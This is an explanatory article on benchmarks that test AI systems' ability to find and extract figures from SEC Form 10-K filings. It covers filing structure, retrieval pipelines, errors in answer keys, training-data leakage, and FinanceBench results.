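# Benchmarks that ask AI systems to extract figures from SEC Form 10-K filings

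## What a 10-K contains and what the tests ask for

Form 10-K is the annual report that most US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It covers the company's business, its risks and its audited accounts. Since 2021, researchers have used these filings to test AI systems. They ask for a figure that appears in a filing, or one that can be calculated from several others with simple arithmetic, and check whether the system reports it correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of these questions and their answers.

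Most of the questions are not hard for a trained person with the right page open. *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan et al., 2023) describes its questions as "clear-cut and straightforward to answer" and offers them as a minimum standard. Much of the difficulty comes from the 10-K itself, which is long, repetitive and full of numbers that look like the right one.

### The document

SEC rules fix the order of topics in a 10-K, and each topic has a numbered Item. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains each one. Item 1 covers the business, Item 1A the risks, and Item 3 lawsuits. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the company's managers explain the year's results. Item 8 contains the financial statements, which an independent accountant has audited, and the notes to them. Items 10 to 14 cover directors, executive pay and the auditor's fees. Companies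 often put some of this information in a separate proxy statement and only refer to it in the 10-K, so a figure that the form requires can be missing from the file.

Amcor's *Form 10-K* (2020) is a fairly ordinary example. Amcor makes packaging for food, drinks and medical products, and its filing has 121 numbered pages. The risk factors start on page 10 and the MD&A on page 24. The financial statements fill only five pages, 48 to 52, and the notes take up about sixty more. *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,999 corporate annual reports averaging 138 pages, though many of them contain more than a 10-K does. Islam and colleagues mention filings of up to 250 pages.

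Three financial statements matter most for the tests. The income statement, which some companies call the statement of operations or of earnings, covers sales, costs and profit over the year. The balance sheet covers what the company owns and owes on a single day. The cash flow statement covers the money that came in and went out. Amcor's statements for fiscal 2020 show, in the same order, net sales of $12,467.5 million, total assets of $16,442.1 million, and $1,384.2 million of cash from operations.

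A line in a financial statement is usually a total, with the detail in a numbered note. Amcor's balance sheet has a single line for property, plant and equipment, $3,614.8 million. Note 8 breaks this down into land, buildings and machinery totaling $6,885.6 million, less $3,223.8 million of accumulated depreciation and $47.0 million of impairment. The figure for buildings alone is therefore in the note, not on the balance sheet. The same figure can also appear in several places with different precision. AMD's MD&A for 2022 gives revenue as $23.6 billion, while the company's table of results by segment lists it as 23,601, in millions.

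The "in millions" label is the first of several conventions that a reader has to find in one part of the page and apply to another. It appears once, in small type under the title, and every number below it omits six zeros. Companies choose their own scale. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, reproduces statements from many filers. Adobe's for 2015 are in thousands, so its cash appears as 876,560. One question about 3M requires an answer in billions, although the balance sheet is in millions.

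Fiscal years can also cause errors because they can differ from calendar years. Amcor's year ends on June 30, so its fiscal 2020 began in July 2019. Adobe's fiscal 2015 ended on November 27, and AMD's ended on December 26. Systems must also choose the right column, since a balance sheet normally shows two years of figures and the income and cash flow statements normally show three. Most companies put the newest year on the left, but Amazon's 2017 statements put the oldest there, so a system that has learned to take the first number after the label will return sales for 2015 instead of 2017.

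Finally, a company may later report a different figure for a year that an earlier filing already covered, because it corrected an error or regrouped its businesses. After such a restatement, the same question has two defensible answers. A second version can exist even when the numbers barely change. Amcor, for example, filed updated copies of its fiscal 2019 statements in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report events between their regular reports.

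### EDGAR, tags and file formats

All these documents go into EDGAR, the SEC's public filing database. It holds millions of filings and takes in about 4,700 more a day, according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. Anyone can download them for free, but the SEC limits access to ten requests a second, according to its *Accessing EDGAR Data*, which matters when running an automated system over thousands of questions.

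A filing on EDGAR consists of multiple files. Amcor's *Form 10-K* (2021) contains 170 documents, according to its index. The report itself is a single HTML web page of about four megabytes. The other documents include contracts, a list of subsidiaries, and the certifications that the chief executive and chief financial officer must sign.

The web page contains XBRL tags, which are machine-readable labels. A number's tag identifies what the number measures, its date or period, and its unit. Companies used to submit the tagged data as a separate exhibit. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in June 2018 and phased in, they now embed the tags in the report, so people and programs read the same file. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* page says companies must tag a 10-K's cover page and financial statements, including footnotes and schedules, but does not list management's discussion.

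A program could find Amcor's receivables by looking up the tag. But benchmarks are meant to measure how well an AI system reads, and many questions concern prose, or ratios that no company tags. Benchmark builders can still take their correct answers from the tags. Moslonka and colleagues did so for US companies, and warn that values from this source may include restatements.

Many benchmarks use PDFs instead of EDGAR's HTML. FinanceBench (Islam et al.) comes with a folder of PDFs, and its data file links 3M's report for 2018 to a PDF on the company's investor site. When the SEC modernised EDGAR in 1999, it accepted official filings in HTML or plain text and allowed PDFs only as unofficial copies. The current rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still treats PDFs that way.

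The file format affects scoring. With PDFs, a benchmark can record which page holds the answer and check whether a system found it. An HTML filing is one continuous document, where a page number such as "50" is only text between two tables. Page numbers can mislead even in PDFs. Amcor (2022) bound its 10-K into an annual report, where the 10-K keeps its own numbering from 1 to 114, with other numbered pages before and after it.

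### One question, taken apart

FinanceBench includes the question "What is Amcor's year end FY2020 net AR (in USD millions)?" The rest of the question specifies the viewpoint of an analyst who has only the balance sheet. AR is accounts receivable, the money customers owe for goods they have already received, and "net" means after subtracting what the company does not expect to collect. On Amcor's balance sheet, which is in millions, this figure is listed as "Trade receivables, net" between cash and inventories. The row shows 1,615.9 in the column for June 30, 2020, and 1,864.3 in the column to its right, for the year before.

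The answer in the filing is 1,615.9. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) prints the item as an example of the data. Besides the question, the item includes the name of the filing, the text of the balance sheet as evidence, the evidence page (49), and the gold answer (the one the benchmark counts as correct), "$1616.00". Because the gold answer is rounded, a grader that required an exact character match would mark a system wrong for copying the figure exactly as it appears in the filing.

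Amcor printed "50" at the foot of the evidence page, and its table of contents agrees, but the benchmark's page number differs because it counts from zero, according to the field descriptions in the *FinanceBench* repository. Patronus AI, the company that released the benchmark, maintains that repository. Tesseract Academy (2026), in *Open research, July 2026*, located 187 of the evidence pages by matching their text, and all 187 were exactly one page later than the benchmark's numbers would indicate if counted from one. Anyone who scores a search system against these numbers without correcting for the difference will mark correct pages as wrong.

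An easy mistake is to answer 1,864.3, the figure in the next column. It has the right company, row, page and unit, but is about 15% too high. It also appears in other documents, including Amcor's *Exhibit 99.2*, where it is the comparison figure beside 1,789.5, the receivables at the end of September 2019. A careless search might also return 1,789.5, because that date fell within fiscal 2020. Within the 10-K itself, the cash flow statement has a line labelled "Trade receivables" with 133.3 in the 2020 column, which is the cash effect of the change over the year. Note 4 also lists "Trade receivables" of 425.6, which Amcor took over when it bought a competitor, Bemis.

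Sometimes the text of a filing is damaged before an AI system reads it. The website Equibles keeps a plain-text copy of Amcor's 2020 filing that is missing most of the 2020 column of the balance sheet. Only the rows with dollar signs in the original, such as cash and total assets, still show both years. The receivables row had no dollar signs, and it now shows only the 2019 figure, 1,864.3. A model asked for 2020 receivables would give that figure if it read this copy faithfully, without making any error in reasoning.

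### What the systems do

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and putting a whole filing into it is called long-context reading. Moslonka and colleagues put the average annual report at about 126,000 tokens. In 2023, Islam and colleagues worked with windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2, and had to cut off the end of filings that did not fit.

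The other common approach is to search the filing first and read only what the search returns. A program splits the filing into short stretches of text called chunks. Kobeissi and Langlais used chunks of 1,024 tokens and had neighbouring chunks share 128 tokens, so that a sentence at a boundary may still appear whole in one of them. An average report split this way would make about 140 chunks. The program then ranks the chunks by how well they match the question, using one of two standard methods.

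Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, gives less credit for each further repetition of a word, and lowers the scores of long passages, which match more words by chance. The Amcor question is hard for BM25 because it has "AR" where the balance sheet has "Trade receivables", and "FY2020" where the balance sheet has "June 30, 2020". Kobeissi and Langlais tried to address such mismatches with a simple program that expands accounting abbreviations and turns "FY18" into "fiscal year 2018" before the search.

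Embedding search is meant to handle the mismatch in wording. A second model converts the question and each chunk into long lists of numbers, *E(q)* and *E(c)*, that represent their meaning. The search ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between *E(q)* and *E(c)*, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. "AR" and "receivables" can then land near each other. The drawback is that Amcor's balance sheets for 2020 and 2021 also get similar lists, because they share a layout and almost all their words and differ mainly in the digits.

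A retrieval pipeline uses these parts in a fixed order. It searches, passes the best few chunks (five in the study by Kobeissi and Langlais) to a language model with the question, and returns the model's answer. If the balance sheet is not among those chunks, the model cannot search again. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next action, so it can search, open a document, and search again if the document is for the wrong year. The program that supplies the agent's tools and sets its limits is called the harness.

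Whatever the design, a correct answer to the Amcor question normally depends on all of the following:

1. Understanding the question: "net AR" is trade receivables, net, and "FY2020" is the year that ended on June 30, 2020.
2. Finding the filing, which Amcor submitted in August 2020, among its other reports and everybody else's.
3. Finding the balance sheet within it.
4. Taking the receivables row.
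5. Taking the 2020 column.
6. Applying the scale, which here happens to match the one in the question.
7. Doing the arithmetic, if there is any. (Here there is none. A question about receivables as a share of sales would need a second figure, from another statement.)
8. Writing the result in a form that the grader accepts.

Small failure rates add up quickly over a chain like this. A system that got each of eight steps right 95% of the time would answer about 66% of the questions correctly if its errors were independent. Real errors are surely not independent, but the illustration shows how a system can look competent at every step and still be unreliable overall.

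The final score also can't show which step failed. Kobeissi and Langlais note that a pipeline's low score may mean that the search returned the wrong chunks or that the model misread the right ones. An error can also go undetected, since a system that opened Amcor's report for the following year by mistake could still get full marks by finding the June 2020 receivables in the prior-year column.

### From a passage to the whole database

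The early benchmarks tested only the last steps. FinQA (2021) has over 8,000 questions and answers written by financial experts, and TAT-QA (2021) has 16,552 drawn from 182 financial reports. ConvFinQA (2022) arranges 14,115 questions into 3,892 conversations. A later question may depend on an earlier answer, so the system must also keep track of what "it" or "the year before" refers to. All three benchmarks supply a short passage, typically a table with some text around it, so the system has to read and calculate but doesn't have to find the table. A good score on FinQA is therefore evidence about steps 4 to 7, but very little evidence about whether the system could have located the passage in a filing.

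DocFinQA later kept FinQA's questions but replaced each passage with the full filing it came from, which raised the average input from roughly 700 words to more than 123,000. Because the questions stayed the same, a drop in accuracy from FinQA to DocFinQA is probably due to the extra text.

FinanceBench, whose public sample has 150 questions, let researchers vary how much help a system gets. Islam and colleagues ran the same questions with no document, with the evidence page or relevant statement supplied (the oracle setting), with the filing in the context window, with a search index of that one filing, and with a shared index of all 360 or so documents in the benchmark. The shared index added step 2, because a chunk from the wrong company or year could outrank the right one. The oracle setting removes the search, so any remaining errors come from the reading, the arithmetic or the answer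 key.

Later benchmarks widened the range of questions and documents. SECQUE has 565 expert-written questions, which cover trends, ratios, risk factors and analysts' insights, according to Lin, He and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*. LEDGER moved from the 10-K to the full annual report, including its figures and chief executive's letters, and has separate tasks for finding the page, extracting one figure from a report, and extracting all 31 figures on a list.

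From 2025, tests such as Finance Agent also required the system to find the filing. The agent gets a question and some tools, including a search of EDGAR, and has to work out which company, form and year it needs. Searching EDGAR is much harder than searching an index of 360 preselected documents, because it holds millions of filings, including quarterly reports, amendments and 8-Ks that repeat a 10-K's tables. The agent also has to decide when it has searched enough. This kind of test is the closest to an analyst's work, but its wrong answers are the hardest to diagnose, because the error may come from any of the eight steps or from the search tool that the harness provided.

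## Where the questions and the correct answers come from

A system can also lose marks because the answer key is wrong, and the way the key is made largely determines which mistakes it contains. Some benchmark builders pay people with finance training to read the filings, while others take the values from XBRL tags. Some now use a language model to draft the questions and people to check them.

### Experts and templates

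For FinanceBench, Islam and colleagues hired people with finance backgrounds, then used a program to generate more questions from their work. The full benchmark has 10,231 questions about 40 companies, based on 361 filings released between 2015 and 2023. 10-Ks make up about three quarters of the filings and account for 93% of the questions. The other filings include quarterly reports and earnings releases.

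Most of the questions (7,983) come from templates. Two annotators searched the main financial statements of 32 companies for 2015 to 2022 for 18 "base metrics", such as total revenue and net income. They skipped any metric that wasn't clearly shown in a single statement, and typically found 14 per filing. A program then combined base metrics into derived ones, such as net margin (net income divided by revenue), and put the company, year and metric into a question template. The templates had 22 opening clauses and 14 endings to vary the wording.

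Templates produce thousands of questions with little work, but the questions aren't independent. If an annotator copied the wrong revenue for Boeing in 2019, the error would spread to every margin, turnover ratio and multi-year average that uses it. The template questions also never depend on a figure that appears only in a note, because the annotators worked from the three main statements. They left out ambiguous metrics too, so the remaining ones are less ambiguous than those an analyst has to deal with.

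Islam and colleagues produced another 925 questions by asking 25 standard questions, such as whether the company had paid a dividend in the past year, about each of 37 companies in the set. Annotators wrote the last 1,323, each for a specific company and report. They were instructed to avoid questions that require only extraction, but Islam and colleagues later found that many of the annotators' questions in the public sample are of that kind. Of the 8,908 template and standard questions, 28% require only extraction, 66% require a calculation or a comparison of numbers, and 6% require a logical judgment. A score on the full set would therefore depend on arithmetic at least as much as on finding the figures.

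FinanceBench's annotators named each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, except for Johnson & Johnson, whose year ends in the first few days of January. A fiscal year that ended in January 2023 is therefore FY2023, even if the company calls it fiscal 2022, as some retailers do. In that case, a system that uses the company's label would give the figure for the wrong year.

Twenty annotators joined the project, many of them treasury analysts, finance MBAs or junior analysts. Five left early because of quality problems, and Islam and colleagues discarded their work. A senior analyst reviewed the work of the other fifteen, and the team checked roughly 10 to 20% of each person's cases every week. At the end, the team rechecked about 10% of the standard and annotator-written questions. Despite these reasonable precautions, most of the gold answers depend on one person's reading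 of the filing.

Few outside researchers work with the full set, because Islam and colleagues make it available only under licence. Most use the public sample of 150, which has 50 template questions, 50 standard ones and 50 that annotators wrote. Template questions make up 78% of the full set but only a third of the sample, so a score on the sample is not an estimate of the score on the full set. The sample covers 84 filings from 32 companies, including 64 10-Ks, according to *Bad Genius* (2026), a paper about improving agent harnesses that used the sample to test its own. The sample is also too small for a two-point gap between systems to mean much. If a system gets 80% of the questions right, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way on all 150 questions and about 11 on the 50 template questions alone.

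### Labels from XBRL

LEDGER, by Moslonka and colleagues, has 118,048 correct answers, far more than annotators could reasonably copy by hand. Its 4,999 reports come from 738 companies and cover fiscal years 2009 to 2024. Each report has about 24 answers, drawn from a set of 31 metrics that all appear in the three main financial statements.

A program takes the values for US-listed companies from the SEC's XBRL data and those for companies listed elsewhere from Yahoo Finance. Data from Alpha Vantage, another vendor, can fill remaining gaps but never overwrites a value from the other two sources.

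Using XBRL avoids copying errors, but someone must still decide which tag corresponds to "revenue". As *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) explains, a company can pick a tag from a shared dictionary or create its own. The LEDGER code therefore lists candidate tags for each metric in order of preference. *KPI_analysis*, the documentation of an early version of that code, gives the example of revenue, for which some companies use the tag "Revenues" and others use a much longer one for revenue from contracts with customers, excluding certain taxes. A company that also earns money from leases, for instance, can have total revenues well above its revenue from customer contracts. If the program picks the narrower tag in that case, the label will be lower than the total on the income statement.

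Moslonka and colleagues deal with some of these cases by splitting one metric into several. LEDGER has separate labels for cash with and without restricted cash, equity with and without minority shareholders, and three definitions of long-term debt. The separate labels help only if the question makes clear which one applies.

Restatements cause a different problem. According to *KPI_analysis*, the early code keeps the most recently filed value for each company and year, so a figure from an amended 10-K replaces the original. The system reads an annual report that still shows the original figure, so it would be marked wrong for copying that figure correctly.

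The vendors' data contains errors. When Moslonka and colleagues looked up companies that they had listed under the London Stock Exchange, Yahoo's data redirected about 72% of the ticker symbols to US listings without warning, so they added a check. The same ticker can belong to different companies on different exchanges, so without the check some reports could have been matched with another company's figures. XBRL data also contains mistakes, since companies do the tagging themselves. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier research that found wrong amounts, wrong signs and missing elements. Moslonka and colleagues publish the source and exact tag for every label, so a user who suspects an error can trace it.

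LEDGER also labels the pages where each figure appears. A program searched each report for pages containing the value, after adjusting for units, and a language model (Qwen 3.6) graded each of these pages as the primary source, a mention in passing, or irrelevant. This produced over a million graded pairs of questions and pages. A domain expert checked 60 of them and agreed with the model on 55 (91.6%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

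Because the search starts from the value, a label that disagrees with the printed report will often match no page. Moslonka and colleagues kept only questions with at least one relevant page for the tasks of finding a page and extracting a single figure, which should also have removed many of the bad labels. The task of extracting every metric from a report uses all 13,519 labels in the test set, so a perfect reader would probably score somewhat below 100% on it.

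### Questions that language models draft

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, worded LEDGER's questions by writing several templates for each metric. Builders of other benchmarks give a model one or more pages of a filing and ask it for a question, an answer and the passage that supports the answer. A program removes duplicates and malformed items, and people check the rest. This method costs much less than hiring annotators to write everything, and it can cover the notes and the prose, which FinanceBench's templates leave out.

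Reviewers have to check the questions, answers and evidence thoroughly. The human reviewers' form in *FinTradeBench* (2026) lists fatal flaws, including the wrong company, the wrong period, an unanswerable question and an answer that the evidence does not support. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark built on financial documents with tables and charts, annotators started with 759 candidate questions, discarded 159 and revised 494 of the remaining 600. They corrected the references to the evidence in 451 cases, the solution code in 80 and the question itself in 36. Most of these corrections would not affect the grading of final answers, but they matter a lot for testing page search.

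Drafts by a model have their own risks. The model writes the question with the page in its input and tends to reuse the page's words, so a keyword search finds the page more easily than it would for a real user who types "net AR". If the model is given only one page, it can't check whether another table in the filing has a different figure that fits the question equally well, such as the second "Trade receivables" line in Amcor's Note 4. It may also misread a table, and a tested system that uses a similar model may then make the same mistake and be marked correct.

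The human check is weaker if the reviewer sees the draft answer first, because it's easy to approve a plausible number. A reviewer who answered the question before seeing the draft would catch more errors, but the effort would be closer to that of writing the question by hand.

### How often the key is wrong

Islam and colleagues believe that FinanceBench's gold answers are high-quality, but they admit that some are contestable. Whether a company is "capital-intensive", for example, depends on which evidence an analyst considers most important. They graded models' answers by hand and accepted valid ones that differed from the gold answer. A program that compares each answer with a single gold answer can't accept these alternatives.

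Tesseract Academy checked the files of the public sample against each other. All 189 evidence passages appear in the page text that the benchmark supplies. The release gives the gold answers both in a dataset file and in the files with the original models' results, and these disagree for 15 of the 51 questions with comparable numerical answers. Each time the difference is a factor of exactly 100, because one file has a percentage such as 1.9% and the other has the ratio, 0.019. Anyone who scores automatically against the wrong file will mark correct answers as wrong. Of the 51 gold answers, 32 don't appear in the evidence because they are ratios or averages that the filing doesn't print. None of these checks would detect an annotator's mistake in copying a figure from the wrong row.

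In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) re-answered the questions in versions of FinQA and TAT-QA that ask for answers in the form of code. They corrected the answers to 55 of 795 FinQA questions (6.9%) and clarified the wording of another 58. For TAT-QA, they corrected 19 of 288 answers (6.6%) and clarified 9 questions.

In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 60.9% on the FinQA questions before the revision and 87.4% after it. Tang and colleagues changed only 14% of the questions, so the corrections can explain at most 14 points of that 26.5-point gain. They also changed the grading criteria between the two measurements, so it is impossible to say how much the incorrect answer keys had lowered the score.

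An error analysis in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) suggests a lower rate for FinQA. Of 100 wrong answers, it attributes 7 to a gold answer or question that was incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous. If the system had failed on a quarter of the benchmark, for example, these faults would have affected less than 2% of all questions. Reviewing only the wrong answers misses faulty keys that the system happened to match, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two rates. The two groups may also have had different standards for calling a gold answer wrong.

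More recent benchmarks have similar problems, according to *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, a Substack post by a former hedge fund analyst who writes as theagenticanalyst. The analyst found errors in 2.2% of the answers in FinRetrieval, mostly mechanical ones such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. In BigFinanceBench, 12% of the public questions had problems, and these were errors of analysis, such as reference answers that contradicted their own inputs. They occurred despite plenty of expert labour, as *BigFinanceBench* (2026) lists 52 annotators and 12 reviewers for its 928 questions. In FrontierFinance, which has 220 open-ended research questions, the analyst found problems in 74% of the answer keys.

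The author competes with the company behind FrontierFinance, so the criticism may be biased. To check, the author mixed 73 of the flagged answer keys with 20 that had seemed fine, removed the labels, and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic judge them independently. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73, but in only 5 of the 20. They agreed much less about severity. OpenAI's model classified 54 of the 73 as keys that would make a correct answer fail, while Anthropic's classified 29 that way.

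The three rates are not really comparable, but their order makes sense, because a copied figure can be wrong in only a few ways, while a calculation involves choices and a research question often has no single correct answer. For figures from 10-Ks, an error rate of roughly 2 to 7% in the gold answers seems a fair guess. These errors hardly matter when systems score 50%, but when systems score 95%, many of their remaining "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

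Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy, taken from an earlier version of the benchmark, Financial Touchstone. To check the baseline against the newer data, two annotators independently answered 46 questions and settled disagreements by going back to the report. Spörer found the result consistent with the baseline, though 46 questions can only confirm such a figure to within about 11 percentage points.

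The human score of 82.8% does not show how accurately people extract figures from 10-Ks. Financial Touchstone's 495 reports come from 22 countries, and most are not 10-Ks (Ralph Lauren's is an exception). Several of its six standard questions ask for lists, such as all of a company's business segments or its key financial metrics, and people often left something out. A trained person copying a single labelled figure from a balance sheet would surely do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human baseline, at 88.4%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the models' scores exclude questions where the search failed to find enough text, while the human score includes every kind of error.

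Spörer also used the models to find mistakes in the key. After a trial run, people reviewed every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong and corrected the key where it was at fault. They revised 67 incomplete answers in the key and 15 with unsupported claims, about 2.8% of the benchmark. This method is efficient, but it misses any mistake that the models and the annotator both made.

An answer key can also be correct for only one reading of an ambiguous question. *FinInteract* (2026) compared answers with both the intended reading and the default one, usually the headline figure that a non-expert would assume. When given retrieved passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the default reading 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1%. A benchmark that accepted only the headline figure would score the model about three times as high as one that accepted only the intended answer. FinanceBench's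 templates reduce this ambiguity by specifying which financial statement to use or adding phrases such as "as reported by management", though this makes the questions clumsier.

### Questions that leak into training data

Even an answer key with no errors stops being useful if the system was trained on it. Web training text can include the 10-Ks on EDGAR and the benchmarks on sites such as GitHub. A model trained on a filing may have memorized a figure from it. In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo answered 9% of the FinanceBench sample correctly without any document. If the benchmark was also in the training data, the model may have memorized the gold answer. Removing the dataset's files from the training data doesn't fully solve this, because papers and blog posts also print example questions with their answers.

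*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides evidence of this from outside finance. It tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5.

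None of the 20 benchmarks was financial, so this doesn't show that FinanceBench has leaked. But its public sample has only 150 questions and has been online since 2023, so at least one model has very likely trained on it.

Researchers have checked whether data from financial benchmarks leaked into models' training data, with mostly reassuring results. If models had memorised old reports, they should do better on those than on new ones. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), which uses Japanese annual reports, found no such pattern in its fraud detection task. In Spörer's results, accuracy was slightly higher for newer reports, rising from 76.8% for 2021 to 81.0% for 2023. Spörer also points out that accuracy fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search had not returned enough of the report, whereas a model that remembered the answers should not have needed the text.

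This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the task is to answer only from the retrieved text, and a model that follows this instruction might not use memorized answers. The four models that Spörer tested last, which have the latest training data, got 20 to 29% right without sufficient text, well above the 12 to 13% of the two Claude models. They may just be better at using partial information, and a different version of the grader marked their answers. But Spörer had put the questions and gold answers online for free download in November 2025 (Spörer, 2025, *FinancialTouchstone Dataset*), and says that leakage can't be ruled out.

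The obvious way to keep questions out of AI training data is to leave most of them unpublished. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) released 70 of its 1,000 questions, following the example of Finance Agent v2. *BankerToolBench* (2026) has a set of unreleased tasks of the same kind as its public ones, and a much higher score on the public tasks is a sign that a system was trained on them. Its public files also contain a canary, a unique string that lets AI developers find the files and remove them from training data if they search for it.

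The drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check its answer key. Tesseract Academy, Tang and colleagues, and the Substack author found errors in questions that anyone could download. Users of a private benchmark have to trust that its builders checked for errors themselves.

The other option is to use filings that came out after the model's training data ended, which according to *EDINET-Bench* is the only way to rule out contamination completely. The choice of question still matters, because a new 10-K also repeats figures from earlier years, which the model may know from older filings. The protection also ends once someone trains a model on newer data. XBRL makes a benchmark easier to update. Moslonka and colleagues have released the code that builds LEDGER's labels, so anyone could make a new set from each year's filings, while a new edition of FinanceBench would need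 another team of annotators.

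## Finding the right filing among many

Before a system can read a figure, it has to find the filing that contains it. Most questions include a company's name and a year, but a retrieval pipeline normally searches chunks instead of whole filings, and a chunk from the middle of a 10-K often includes neither.

### Why filings look alike

Companies reuse text from their earlier filings. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the openings of two 10-Ks that Agilysys, a maker of hospitality software, filed in May 2020 and May 2021. The first sentences are identical, so a search can't use them to tell one year's filing from the other's.

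Filings from different companies also resemble each other. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) shows tables from the 2023 10-Ks of Amazon, Meta and Walmart that have similar titles and row labels and differ mainly in the numbers. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes risk and compliance language that recurs almost verbatim from company to company. Because a passage on the right topic from the wrong company looks like an excellent match, this language misleads even rerankers, which are slower models that read the question together with each search result and re-sort the results.

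To measure how much filings resemble one another, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut 25 10-Ks from five technology companies into 4,490 chunks and compared the embeddings in pairs. The average cosine similarity was only 0.054 higher for two chunks from the same filing than for two chunks from different filings. A random pair from the same filing is more similar than a random pair from different filings about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

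Sometimes the question is too vague to identify the right filing. One example in *MIDR* (2026) asks "What were the total restructuring charges for the year 2020?", and the gold answer is on page 204 of Wells Fargo's 2021 annual report. Keyword search did not place that page in its first 100 results, because many other companies' reports also mention restructuring charges. Adding a model-written summary of each table to the index moved the page to first place. This large improvement was lucky, since nothing in the question points to Wells Fargo.

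### FinanceBench's experiment of 2023

The clearest measurement of what the filing search costs is still the one that Islam and colleagues made in 2023, although its models are long out of date. They put FinanceBench's 150 public questions to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in 16 combinations of model, setting and prompt, which produced 2,400 answers. They kept wrong answers apart from refusals, where the model stated that it lacked the information. The main results were:

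| What the model received | Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document (closed book) | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 (9%) | 5 | 131 |
| Chunks from one index of all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 (19%) | 20 | 101 |
| Chunks from one index of all filings | Llama 2 | 29 (19%) | 104 | 17 |
| Chunks from an index of the right filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 (50%) | 17 | 58 |
| Chunks from an index of the right filing | Llama 2 | 62 (41%) | 81 | 7 |
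| The whole filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 (79%) | 26 | 6 |
| The whole filing | Claude 2 | 114 (76%) | 32 | 4 |
| The evidence pages (oracle) | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 (85%) | 22 | 0 |

(The paper prints 126 refusals for the closed-book test, but its totals only add up with 131.)

GPT-4-Turbo scored only ten points higher with a search across all the filings than with no document. Some of the questions it answered correctly without a document probably didn't require one, because the sample includes questions such as which industry a company operates in.

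Moving next from a shared index to an index of only the right filing raised accuracy by 31 points. Islam and colleagues used the same questions, embedding model and database in both settings, so the difference is a fairly clean estimate of how much accuracy is lost when the system has to find the filing. Replacing the chunks with the whole filing added another 29 points. This removes the search within the filing, but the model has to read up to about 100,000 tokens. Supplying only the evidence pages produced ten more correct answers and left 22 wrong answers that better search could not have prevented.

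The 79% also depends on where the question appears in the prompt. When Islam and colleagues placed it before the filing instead of after, GPT-4-Turbo fell to 25% and Claude 2 fell from 76% to 37%. They suspect that the models failed to retain the question over thousands of tokens. Given only the evidence pages, GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first, at 89%. A different prompt could therefore have made the switch from chunks to whole filings look like a large loss in accuracy.

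GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 got the same number right with the shared index, which suggests that search limited both. When the search failed, GPT-4-Turbo usually refused to answer, with 101 refusals and 20 wrong answers, while Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers. An analyst is much better off with a refusal, which means a few minutes of looking, than with a wrong figure, which can end up in a valuation. Better search mostly turned GPT-4-Turbo's refusals into correct answers and barely changed the number of wrong ones. When given the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo almost stopped refusing, but its wrong answers rose from 17 to 26.

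Kobeissi and Langlais repeated the comparison in 2026 with a newer embedding model, BGE-M3. Restricting the search to the right filing raised the share of evidence pages found from 0.34 to 0.60, even though the unrestricted search had already returned at least one chunk from the right filing for 88% of the questions. The other four chunks returned for a question can still come from other filings.

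### Fin-RATE: larger, and more analytical

FinanceBench's shared index held 360 documents. Jiang and colleagues built Fin-RATE from 2,472 filings by 43 companies, dated 2020 to 2025. They split the filings at the SEC's Item boundaries into 15,311 chunks that average 2,649 words. The filings include quarterly reports, 8-Ks and proxy statements, but 73% of the 7,500 questions refer to 10-Ks. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years.

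Many of these questions don't ask for a figure. One asks how Agilysys's product range changed between two years, and another asks how Eagle Materials and Veracyte, a medical testing company, described the effects of the pandemic. The grading is also strict, and an accurate but incomplete answer counts only as "partial". GPT-5 answered 1,074 of the 2,500 single-passage questions correctly and got "partial" on another 1,036, even though it was given the gold passage. Human experts got 92.4% fully right. A score of 43% on Fin-RATE therefore doesn't mean a model misreads more than half of the figures it looks up.

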